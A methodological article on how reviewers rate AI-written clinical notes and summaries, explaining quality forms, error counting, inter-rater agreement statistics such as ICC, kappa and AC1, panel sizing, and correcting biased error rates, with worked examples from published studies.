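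Real studies show a similar pattern. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that AI scribe software drafted from 97 recorded consultations with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. Reviewers scored the notes with a modified PDQI-9 and also recorded whether each one contained a hallucination. The average scores were nearly the same, at 4.25 out of 5 for the physicians' notes and 4.20 for the AI notes, but the reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the AI notes. Overall, they still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%.

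All five authors list Suki, the company that makes the scribe, as an affiliation, though the hallucination result is unfavorable to its product. They report high agreement between reviewers, using a statistic that compares the spread of two scores with the spread expected from random scoring. If one reviewer gives a 4 and the other a 5, the statistic is 0.75, which already counts as high. When most scores are 4s and 5s, the statistic can be high even if reviewers don't agree on which notes are better.

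Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods most directly, in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. They ran recordings of eight simulated consultations through seven commercial scribes, and reviewers checked the notes against a transcript, marking every omission, hallucination and factual inaccuracy. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). One doctor also scored every note on the PDQI-10, a ten-item variant of the PDQI-9 with a maximum score of 50.

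Draper and colleagues converted each error's average severity, w, into an impact of eʷ − e so that trivial errors would not outweigh serious ones. An error with a severity of 4 (very relevant) has an impact of 51.9, about as much as 11 errors with a severity of 2 (negligible), which have an impact of 4.67 each. The base of the exponential is a choice, and a steeper or flatter curve would rank some products differently.

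Five of the seven products had median PDQI-10 scores of at least 45.5, yet every product made errors. The PDQI-10 totals correlated only weakly with the impact of the errors, while the "accurate" item alone correlated more strongly. The weak correlation may partly result from relying on one doctor's scores, since noise in either measure lowers a correlation. But a total that mixes accuracy with organisation and brevity would be a weak guide to clinical risk even if reviewers scored perfectly.

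Weighting the items can make up for some of this, depending on the weights. In the German form, medication contributes 8.2% of the maximum score, while spelling and grammar contribute 7.5% and language 7.3%. A summary with a useless medication section and flawless prose would therefore outscore one with the opposite combination. Bentheim and colleagues based the weights on how important recipients considered each criterion and how much they agreed, so an item can gain weight because recipients agree about it.

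Summed error scores can also look reassuring when some notes contain serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe and checked 356 of their own draft notes for omissions, hallucinations, real information included by mistake, and bias. Each note started with one point for each of the four problems and lost 0.2 for every step of severity on a scale from 0 to 5. The median score was 4.0 out of 4, but 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm.

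A note with a single error of severity 4 would score 3.2, the same as a note with one error of severity 2 and two of severity 1 in different categories. The share of notes with a serious error summarizes the risk much better than the median does.

Overall scales do register errors when there are enough of them. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) found an average of 23.6 errors per case in notes that GPT-4 wrote from 14 simulated consultations. Omissions made up 86% of the errors. The notes averaged 29.7 on the PDQI-9. Kernberg and colleagues report that in earlier research with the form, notes that reviewers called terrible or bad scored 26.2, and those they called good or excellent scored 36.6. The GPT-4 notes scored closer to the first group, which is consistent with their high error count. But a single error may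 not change the score much, and current models are more likely to produce a note with one error than with two dozen.

### What a list of errors leaves out

A summary can be free of omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies and still be bad. One note in Draper's study concerned a patient with a rash that might have been a side effect of apixaban. The scribe recorded the rash separately from the heart condition that the apixaban was treating, and repeated itself in both places. A doctor would have had to connect the two to see that treating one problem might affect the other. The reviewer gave the note 1 out of 5 for organisation, but an error list would have contained little, because the facts were there.

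Usefulness is similarly hard to measure by counting errors. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American health systems and technology companies, recommends the PDQI-9 in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* as a measure of usefulness for human feedback on AI discharge summaries, which is a reasonable use of the form.

Overall scales are also quick to use. A PDSQI-9 rating takes ten minutes, while clinicians in the VeriFact study spent five hours per patient judging individual statements. Draper and colleagues concede that having doctors rate every error may be impractical for routine use.

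A short error form can also be quick. The Davis physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers, not counting reading time. They were checking notes on their own patients, usually within hours of the visit, so an outside reviewer would need much longer. The form defined an omission as anything the physician would have included in their own note, so the count depends on personal style. Only one physician reviewed each note, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

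Asking about errors doesn't guarantee agreement either. Walker's reviewers also answered yes or no to whether each note contained errors or omissions. They agreed on whether a note had omissions for 55% of the notes. If each reviewer reported an omission in about 43% of notes, roughly the overall rate, chance alone would give 51% agreement, and κ would be about 0.08. A "yes" alone has most of the faults of an overall score because it doesn't record which fact was missing or why it mattered.

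### Strict reviewers and careful ones

The best argument for error marking may be that someone else can check it. In Palm's study, one cardiology reviewer, described as a "hard grader", consistently gave lower scores than the others. The study suggests training reviewers or adjusting scores to remove such differences. The five German physicians differed in the same way, with average scores ranging from 74.8% to 87.3%. That gap is two and a half times the standard deviation between summaries.

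A strict reviewer may dislike giving full marks, or may be the only one who read the source properly. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) describes a case where either explanation could be true. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, seven resident physicians used an adapted PDQI to rate GPT-4o summaries of 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Two residents listened to each call and then rated its summary. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average κ was only 0.19, because most scores were near the top of the scale and would often have matched by chance.

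Agreement was worst on five summaries, all rated by the same resident, who gave the lower average in four of them. The resident's very thorough comments were mostly about missing information that could have changed treatment, mistakes about timing, and inferences nobody had stated on the call. Adjusting the scores for strictness would have removed some of the information behind these complaints. If the resident had listed each error with its place in the recording, a colleague could have listened again and decided whether the complaint was justified.

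The Vanderbilt summaries also show why adding a "hallucination" item to an old form isn't enough. The researchers defined a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the call, and the residents applied this definition to reasonable inferences. GPT-4o wrote that one patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, after the physicians had mentioned cirrhosis and confusion but not the diagnosis. The residents marked this as a hallucination. The researchers suggest separate items for fabrications and valid inferences.

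### Using both kinds of form

Draper and colleagues recommend using an overall scale and error marking together, which seems right for most evaluations. The error list should supply the figures for omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies. A few overall items can cover what the list misses, such as whether the summary is organized and whether the next doctor could work from it. Evaluators should report these items separately, since a total would let good organization offset a wrong dose.

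Reviewers should probably complete the error list first. If they begin with a general impression, they may look less hard for mistakes in a summary they have already decided is good.

Most studies that use the PDQI-9 change it, so calling the instrument "validated" can mislead. Weiner's team dropped "up-to-date", and dropped "useful" because they could not agree on what "extremely relevant" meant in practice. Palm's team dropped "up-to-date" and added items for fairness and suitability for the specialty. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* redefines "synthesized" to refer to the reviewer's own understanding of the patient, as presented in the consultation, instead of the author's.

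These changes are sensible because an AI scribe with access to only one consultation may not have the latest test results. But the ICC of 0.83 was measured with the original nine items, which 31 physicians used to rate nine notes written by other physicians. A team that alters the form or uses it on a different kind of document has to measure agreement again for each item, with at least two reviewers reading the same summaries.

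## Reading agreement statistics and deciding how many reviewers to use

The same ratings can look excellent or poor, depending on which statistic a team reports. In the Ghent study of GPT-4o's summaries of discharge letters, Deschepper and colleagues report an ICC of 0.945, which is close to perfect, and a median κ of 0.36, both calculated from the same answers by 31 clinicians. They call the κ "moderate" in their abstract and a sign of "generally low agreement" in their results.

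The κ measures how well two individual clinicians agree. The ICC probably measures the reliability of the 31 clinicians' average answer, which is a much easier standard to meet. Anyone who knows a panel's size can convert one kind of figure into the other.

### From one reviewer to a panel

Suppose each score is the sum of the summary's real quality and some noise, meaning whatever was peculiar to that reviewer on that reading. Let t be the variance of real quality across the summaries and e the variance of the noise. One reviewer's reliability, r, is the share of the variation that comes from real quality:

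r = t / (t + e)

Now k reviewers score the same summaries, and the team averages their scores. Real quality varies as much as before, but the average of k independent errors has a variance of only e/k, so the panel's reliability, R, is:

R = t / (t + e/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by t + e turns t into r and e into 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

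R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a reliability of 0.50 each therefore have a joint reliability of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. To go in the other direction, from a panel to one reviewer, solve for r:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

The formula's predictions are close to real data. *Better Together*, a study of how reliably people grade intelligence reports, found an average ICC of 0.498 for panels of two, 0.608 for panels of three and 0.897 for a panel of 15. Starting from the figure for two, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for 15.

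The PDSQI-9's overall ICC of 0.867, from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, describes the mean score of five physicians. For one physician, it becomes 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57. The same conversion works for the separate attributes:

| | ICC for five physicians | ICC for one (calculated) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |
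| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

The last two columns nearly match even though they come from different formulas, so averaging explains almost all of the difference between 0.867 and 0.575. A hospital can rely on 0.867 if five physicians always score each summary, but it needs 0.575 if only one does.

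An ICC can also overstate agreement by ignoring how strict each reviewer is. Suppose one reviewer gives four summaries 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. An ICC for consistency measures only whether the reviewers rank and space the summaries alike, so it is 1.00. An ICC for absolute agreement also counts the one-point difference, and is 0.77. The PDSQI-9 figures measure consistency. They would be just as high if one of the five physicians had scored every summary a point lower, but that shift would matter to anyone checking whether a model scores above some threshold.

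### The Ghent study in full

Deschepper's team recruited clinicians from three hospitals and two associations of general practitioners in Flanders. The 31 who finished the task were 16 hospital specialists, 13 general practitioners and two other health professionals. A physician had made the 30 letters from the records of patients who had died, removing identifying details, shifting dates and changing some clinical content. GPT-4o summarised each letter once, using the same prompt for all 30.

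Every clinician reviewed every summary, answering 61 yes-or-no questions about layout (such as whether a section was present in the format the prompt required) and 33 about content. If they answered "no" to a content question, they had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. They also rated each summary overall on a four-point scale. The yes-or-no questions alone produced about 87,000 answers.

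Most answers were positive (88% for layout and 78% for content). On a typical content question, 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer. Yet κ between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56. For each kind of content error, agreement measured by Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two reviewers, was 0.198 for missing information, 0.202 for irrelevant details and 0.235 for hallucinations.

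Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap between the low κ and the high ICC to lopsided answers. They argue that when nearly every answer is "yes", κ falls while the ICC stays high. They measured the imbalance with a prevalence index, the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" answers, which was 0.77 for layout and 0.55 for content.

Averaging seems a better explanation. The article does not specify which form of ICC the researchers used, but if it describes the mean of all 31 clinicians, the Spearman–Brown formula gives these figures for one clinician:

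| | Published ICC | ICC for one clinician (calculated) | Published κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 (median of pairs) |
| Layout questions | 0.961 | 0.44 | – |
| Content questions | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 (Fleiss, for "correct") |
| Medication content | 0.825 | 0.13 | – |
| Overall rating | 0.776 | 0.10 | – |

Deschepper's team does not report these results, which are calculated from its published figures. But the two κ values are so close that they leave almost no gap for lopsided answers to explain. The figure of 0.945 also seems unlikely to describe one clinician, because a single-reviewer ICC and κ measure nearly the same thing for yes-or-no answers.

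Lopsided answers lower both κ and the ICC. The layout questions about the conclusion section had the most lopsided answers of any category, with an average prevalence index of 0.96, and the lowest ICC in the study, at 0.654. So the imbalance helps explain why κ is low when most clinicians gave the same answer, but not why the ICC is so much higher than κ.

The calculation also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that the clinicians shared similar overall impressions and differed mainly on individual items. A single clinician's reliability was apparently lower for the overall rating (0.10) than for the content questions (0.24). One reason may be that all 30 summaries came from the same model and prompt, so the clinicians had little difference in quality to agree on.

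One clinician, who started and finished late, agreed with the others much less than they agreed among themselves. Leaving this person out made no significant difference to the ICC, which is reassuring about the panel's average. But a hospital that used only this clinician as its reviewer would get quite different results.

### When errors are rare

Fabrications are uncommon in most summaries, and this makes agreement about them hard to express in one number. Suppose two physicians check 100 summaries for fabrications:

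| | B flags it | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A passes it | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 96 of the 100 summaries. Each flags 3%, so by chance they would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2% of them. κ is therefore (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31.

Positive agreement is more direct. For two reviewers, it equals the F1 score that Bedi and colleagues used. A and B made six flags between them, two of them on the summary they both flagged, so positive agreement is 2/6 = 33%. If one physician flagged a summary, there is a one-in-three chance that the other did too.

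The Ghent figures can be converted to the same measure using Fleiss' κ and the share of answers in each category. When one clinician called something a hallucination, another would have done so about 26% of the time, compared with about 32% for missing information. Hallucinations have the higher κ but the lower positive agreement because clinicians reported missing information five times as often, so they would agree on it more often by chance.

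A third option is AC1, a coefficient that Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed as a replacement for κ. For A and B it is 0.96. These figures all describe the same 100 summaries:

| Measure | Value | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 96% | How often two physicians give the same verdict |
| κ | 0.31 | How far they exceed the agreement of two people handing out flags at random at the same rates |
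| AC1 | 0.96 | How far they exceed chance if the rarity of flags means that few verdicts were guesses |
| Positive agreement | 33% | How often one physician's flag is confirmed by the other's |

With so few flags, κ is also very unstable. If B had flagged one more of the summaries that A flagged, κ would have been 0.56 instead of 0.31.

### The case for and against AC1

Gwet objects to how κ estimates chance agreement. The calculation uses the rate at which two reviewers would agree if every verdict were random, but a physician who passes 97 summaries has presumably read them rather than picked 97 at random. Gwet argues that chance agreement occurs only when at least one reviewer is guessing, and that reviewers guess on only some items.

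Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts are divided. If π is the average share of items that the reviewers flag, the estimated probability of a guess is 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when reviewers flag half of the items and close to 0 when they flag almost none. Two reviewers will agree on half of the guesses, which gives:

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

In the example, π is 0.03, and pₑ is 0.058 for AC1 compared with 0.942 for κ. AC1 is then (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96.

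The best argument for AC1 is that κ can change a great deal even when the reviewers' accuracy does not. Two physicians who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 90.5% of summaries regardless of how many contain an error. But by Gwet's equations, κ is 0.81 if half of the summaries contain an error and only 0.25 if 2% do. If the model improved and errors became rarer, a team could see κ fall and wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

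However, the drop in κ reflects a real change, because a single physician's flag deserves much less trust when errors are rare than when they are common. If 20 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, each of these physicians will correctly flag 19 of those 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so most of their flags will be false alarms. AC1, by contrast, rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

Gwet's model also assumes that any verdict that isn't a guess is correct, which is doubtful in medicine. The Utrecht clinicians who missed most of the faulty handovers in patients' records weren't guessing. A low rate of flags may result from skimming as easily as from certainty.

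The most serious problem for anyone counting rare errors is that AC1 barely changes when agreement about the errors disappears:

| In 100 summaries | Agreement | κ | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flag three each, one in common | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 | 33% |
| A and B flag three each, none in common | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 | 0% |
| A flags three, B flags none | 97% | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0% |

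AC1 is higher in the last row than for two physicians who both found the same error, even though B could have passed every summary in that row without reading it.

Gwet's own example has the same feature. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 94% of them, but a coefficient closely related to κ comes out slightly negative. Gwet calls this a paradox, since one would expect raters who agree so often to be highly reliable. However, the raters put only seven people in the rarer category between them, and they never both put the same person there. If that category were "contains a fabrication", they would not have agreed on a single fabrication, and a negative value would describe their agreement fairly.

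Chart review supplies a real case. In Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, a team of seven nurses at the Maastricht hospital screened 100 records twice for warning signs of an adverse event, without seeing the earlier results. Alongside κ, the researchers calculated a prevalence-adjusted version, which for yes-or-no answers is simply twice the percentage agreement minus one. The results for two of the signs were:

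| | Adverse drug reaction | Unplanned return to surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Records flagged, first and second screening | 2 and 6 | 8 and 12 |
| Flagged both times (calculated) | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement | 92% | 96% |
| κ | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Prevalence-adjusted κ | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| AC1 (calculated) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On the second screening, the nurses found every return to surgery they had found on the first, but none of the drug reactions. Only κ shows this difference clearly. Klein and colleagues attribute the low κ values mainly to the rarity of the signs, and two and six flags are too few for a firm conclusion. But a hospital that wanted to find drug reactions could not rely on these screenings, regardless of the adjusted figure.

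Even a reader who prefers AC1 cannot judge it by the usual labels for κ, because the two statistics are not comparable, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. Researchers apply the labels to AC1 anyway. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder gave a κ of 0.565, which counts as "moderate", while the same diagnoses gave an AC1 of 0.757, which the paper labels "substantial".

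### High agreement on high scores

For scores on a scale, Gwet developed AC2, which counts near misses as partial agreement. The largest study here to rely on it is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a hospital in Groningen. GPT-4o generated the AI versions through a tool in the hospital's Epic software. Two clinicians from a group of eight scored each pair. They worked from written definitions of completeness, correctness and conciseness but had no calibration training.

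For the AI summaries, AC2 was 0.74 for completeness, 0.93 for correctness and 0.87 for the total score. The researchers conclude that agreement was high. (For the completeness of physicians' summaries, the published figure is 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 0.96, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint.)

The researchers acknowledge that scores were bunched near the top of the five-point scale. The median for correctness was 5, and most scores were 4 or 5. This makes a high AC2 almost inevitable. Two reviewers who read nothing and gave each summary a 5 with 80% probability and a 4 otherwise would have an AC2 of about 0.89 if scores one point apart received 75% of full credit, and about 0.97 under another common weighting, which gives 94%.

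An AC2 of 0.93 cannot show that the Groningen clinicians would have picked out the same incorrect summaries, though they were surely not scoring at random. Completeness had a lower AC2, perhaps partly because the clinicians used more of the scale for it.

AC2 can be useful when nearly all the summaries are good. If two reviewers nearly always give them 4 or 5, the ICC could be close to zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that one reviewer gave 5 where the other gave 1. A high AC2 would rule that out. AC2 is a reasonable measure of whether reviewers give similar scores, but it is a poor measure of whether they can tell summaries apart.

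The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary for routine use, and the published counts make it possible to calculate the other statistics:

| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians trusted it | 249 | 279 |
| One did | 34 | 13 |
| Neither did | 9 | 0 |
| Agreement | 88% | 96% |
| κ (calculated) | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| AC1 (calculated) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on rejection (calculated) | 35% | 0% |

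When one clinician rejected an AI summary, the other also rejected it about a third of the time. The two never both rejected a physician-written summary. A hospital that used one clinician to screen out untrustworthy summaries would therefore reject a rather different set depending on who was on duty.

Correctness was also harder to judge than an AC2 of 0.93 suggests, because the clinicians did not have the full patient record. They could compare the two versions in each pair but could not check either against the notes. They reported no hallucinations, but both could easily have missed a plausible one.

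### How many reviewers a team needs

A team that wants a reliable score for each summary can use the Spearman–Brown formula to choose the size of its panel. Solving for k gives:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A common target is a reliability of 0.80. If one physician's reliability is 0.43, as for accuracy on the PDSQI-9, the team needs 0.80 × 0.57 / (0.43 × 0.20) = 5.3 reviewers, which means six. The table gives the panel size for other targets and starting points:

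| One reviewer's reliability | For 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 (PDSQI-9, whole form) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.43 (PDSQI-9, accuracy) | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.24 (Ghent, content questions) | 8 | 13 | 29 |
| 0.10 (Ghent, overall rating) | 21 | 36 | 81 |

These panels take a lot of reviewer time. The PDSQI-9 takes about ten minutes per summary, so six physicians would need about 100 hours in total to review 100 summaries. Improving r often takes less time than adding reviewers. If clearer instructions raised r from 0.24 to 0.43, the team would need six reviewers instead of 13.

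The starting value of r is uncertain. For accuracy on the PDSQI-9, the confidence interval for Krippendorff's alpha runs from 0.22 to 0.565, so a team would need 15 reviewers at the low end and four at the high end. A team should therefore measure r on a large enough sample of its own summaries. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated only ten summaries, and adding more surgeons could not have made up for so small a sample. The panel's ICC for completeness was 0.62, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.88. This corresponds to a reliability of about 0.10 for a single surgeon, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.33.

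A team often needs fewer reviewers to compare two sources of summaries than to score individual summaries. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026), three orthopaedic specialists listened to recordings of 20 consultations and scored two summaries of each, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by the treating surgeon. The ICC for overall impression was only 0.64, yet each specialist independently rated the surgeon's summaries higher, by 0.58 to 0.87 points on a six-point scale.

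For a comparison like this, 260 readings are usually more informative if two reviewers read each of 130 summaries than if 13 reviewers read each of 20, because the first design covers more patients. The team should still divide the work among several people, because a strict reviewer will lower the average no matter how many summaries they read. Reviewers can differ widely, and the New York physicians who reviewed charts for adverse events differed more than fourfold in how often they found one.

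### Errors that reviewers share

The formula only works for noise that differs from one reviewer to the next. If every reviewer makes the same mistake about a summary, averaging preserves the mistake. Worse, the ICC counts it as a real difference between summaries, because the reviewers agree.

Suppose real quality accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, shared mistakes for 10% and individual noise for 60%. One reviewer's reliability will appear to be 0.40, and the average score of 15 reviewers will appear to have a reliability of 0.91. But a quarter of the variation that reviewers agree on comes from shared mistakes, and that fraction would be the same with 1,000 reviewers.

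Something like this may have happened to the cardiac surgeons. Of the five qualities they rated, correctness had the highest ICC, at 0.77. The surgeons gave 35 low scores (1 or 2) for correctness, 26 of them for summaries that seemed to have the wrong day after surgery. The researchers checked the dates against the underlying records and found no such errors in the ten AI summaries, which came from a system built on Llama 3.1 8B. They did find some in four of the ten physicians' notes given to the surgeons for comparison.

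The most likely explanation is that several surgeons trusted the physician's note and marked the AI summary down for contradicting it. If so, their agreement came partly from a shared mistake, and another 15 surgeons with the same notes would probably have repeated it. Checking the dates in the record was more useful than adding reviewers would have been.

Reviewers with the same training may overlook the same kind of omission, so a high ICC does not rule out shared errors. A team can look for these by planting known errors, including reviewers from other professions, or having someone search the record for particular facts.

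### What to report

Koo and Li (2016) describe ten forms of the ICC in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. They say researchers should specify which form they used, but many don't. The ICC of 0.64 that Camathias and colleagues report could be the reliability of a single specialist, in which case the mean of all three would have a reliability of 0.84. If 0.64 is the reliability of the mean, a single specialist's reliability was only 0.37.

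*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* is a good example to follow, although it evaluates answers to patients' questions rather than summaries. It reports the ICC both for one reviewer and for the mean of three, which were 0.250 and 0.500 for accuracy and 0.324 and 0.590 for completeness. The paper treats comparisons between models as provisional for qualities on which even the mean of three reviewers' ratings was unreliable.

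A report on AI summaries should include at least the following, separately for omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies:

- how many reviewers took part, how many read each summary, and whether they worked independently
- the ICC for one reviewer as well as for the panel, with confidence intervals, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement
- for yes-or-no verdicts, how many summaries both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither did
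- for scores, how often reviewers gave each one, so that readers can see any bunching
- the weights, if the team uses AC2 or another statistic that gives credit for near misses.

The counts matter most when errors are rare. A sentence such as "Physicians A and B both reported a fabrication in one summary, only A did in two, only B did in two, and neither did in 95" takes up little more space than a coefficient, and a reader can calculate κ, AC1 and positive agreement from it.

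## Turning disputed ratings into an error rate

An evaluation usually has to turn its reviewers' verdicts into one figure, such as "3% of summaries contain a fabrication". This figure is right on average only if reviewers wrongly flag as many summaries as they wrongly pass. When fabrications are rare, the measured rate tends to be too high, because there are far more sound summaries to flag by mistake than fabrications to miss. Reviewing more summaries makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

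An error rate can also be nearly right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares an AI judge with human labels in a test of systems that recommend items from a catalogue. The judge made 24 mistakes, eight false alarms and 16 misses, so the number of errors it reported was only eight too low.

### Preventable deaths at seven hospitals

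The best-known example of an inflated rate comes from Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). Fourteen internists produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They rated 6.0% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable by optimal care, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). After adjusting for differences between reviewers and for the patients' prognosis, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived three months in good cognitive health with optimal care.

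That twelvefold fall combines a correction for noise with a change of question, since a death can be preventable even if the patient would have died a month later. The two can be separated with the help of Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, who re-analysed the same 383 reviews and kept the original question. In the raw data, 8.6% of the ratings were "probably" or "definitely" preventable. (The figure of 6.0% is a share of deaths, and some deaths had 12 or more reviews while 49 had only one, which probably explains the difference.)

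The researchers split the variation in the ratings into three parts. Real differences between the deaths accounted for 23%, differences in reviewers' strictness for 17%, and inconsistency from one review to the next for the other 60%. They then removed the last two parts to estimate how a typical reviewer would rate each death if there were no noise. On that basis, fewer than 1% of the deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

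Correcting for noise was therefore enough to bring the rate below 1%, so asking whether patients would have lived another three months can have lowered it by only about another half a percentage point. The order of the two adjustments matters, though, because prognosis would also have cut the rate sharply if Hayward and Hofer had applied it first. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) identified 31 possibly preventable deaths at a hospital in Ottawa. In only five of these cases did at least half of the reviewers think the patient would have been alive three months later with error-free care.

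Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, objected that 6% of 111 deaths is only about seven patients, that the patients were elderly veterans, and that fewer than 30 of the deaths had more than two reviews. These are good reasons not to apply the 0.5% to a whole country. But noise had much the same effect in a British set of 191 deaths that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed alongside the American one. There, 9.3% of the raw ratings were "probably" or "definitely" preventable, but almost no deaths remained in those categories after the correction.

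The correction assumes that disagreement is noise. If one physician notices a fatal drug interaction that five colleagues overlook, the typical reviewer finds nothing wrong, and the adjusted rate will leave out the death. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that such ratings aren't objective probabilities and shouldn't be used to count casualties. The same caution applies to an adjusted rate of harmful omissions, which estimates what the average reviewer would report and could miss what the most careful reviewer found.

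### Why a majority vote doesn't remove the bias

Adding two reviewers and taking a majority vote, a common remedy, may not be enough. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) estimated that a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measurement, such as one from 50 reviewers per case. They assumed a reliability of about 0.45 for the average of three reviewers, equivalent to 0.21 for one. More generally, they expect substantial overestimates when the true rate is below 20% and reliability is low to moderate.

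Averaging the scores of only a few reviewers can inflate the share of cases above a cut-off. Suppose physicians score cases on a scale, and that with unlimited reviewers the average scores would form a bell curve with 10% of cases above the cut-off. If the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.45, noise widens the curve by a factor of 1/√0.45 = 1.49. The cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean on the original curve but only 0.86 above it on the wider one, so about 19% of cases exceed it. With 50 reviewers, the figure would be 11%.

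Some cases also move from above the cut-off to below it, but most of the movement is upwards because far more cases start below it.

### Thirty physicians and no answer key

To correct a rate, an evaluator needs to know how accurate the reviewers are. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) estimated this without a reference standard in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*. They had 30 American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 case reports about patients who had poor outcomes after leaving hospital. Each physician used the six-point scale from the Harvard study to judge whether medical care had caused the outcome.

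The physicians had standardised training but no chance to discuss their ratings with each other. One attributed 7% of the outcomes to care and another 68%. The median κ between pairs was 0.26, and some pairs agreed less often than chance would predict. All 30 physicians agreed that seven of the outcomes were not adverse events, but they never all agreed that an adverse event had occurred. Neither years in practice nor experience of reviewing charts predicted a physician's ratings.

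Forster's team then used latent class analysis, which treats the truth about each case as a hidden yes or no and estimates the true rate and the reviewer accuracies that best explain the observed pattern of verdicts. The method attributes any agreement between two reviewers beyond what chance would produce to the truth they are both detecting.

With no other information, the method needs at least three reviewers. Their yes-or-no verdicts on a case can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Two reviewers provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers would fit equally well.

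A computer starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict on each case, and scores every reviewer against it. It then uses those scores to recalculate the probability that each case is an adverse event, giving the better reviewers more weight. It repeats the scoring and recalculation until the results barely change.

For Forster's physicians, the estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and the specificity from 0.50 to 0.98. The same verdicts gave three different rates:

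| Method | Share of outcomes that were adverse events |
|---|---|
| Majority of the 30 physicians | 34.8% |
| Average of the individual physicians' rates | 39.7% |
| Latent class analysis | 46.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 47.6%.)

Here the correction raised the rate, because adverse events were common in this sample and physicians often missed them.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

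Latent class analysis usually assumes that reviewers err independently, meaning that one physician's mistake on a case doesn't make another physician more likely to get it wrong. The results can depend heavily on this assumption. In Forster's model, a case that 13 of the 30 physicians flagged had a 93% probability of being an adverse event, even though 17 had rejected it. The model assumes that each physician has a 17% chance of wrongly flagging a case that isn't an adverse event, so about five of the 30 would typically do so, and 13 would be very unlikely. But if some outcomes only look as though care caused them, 13 physicians could easily make the same mistake.

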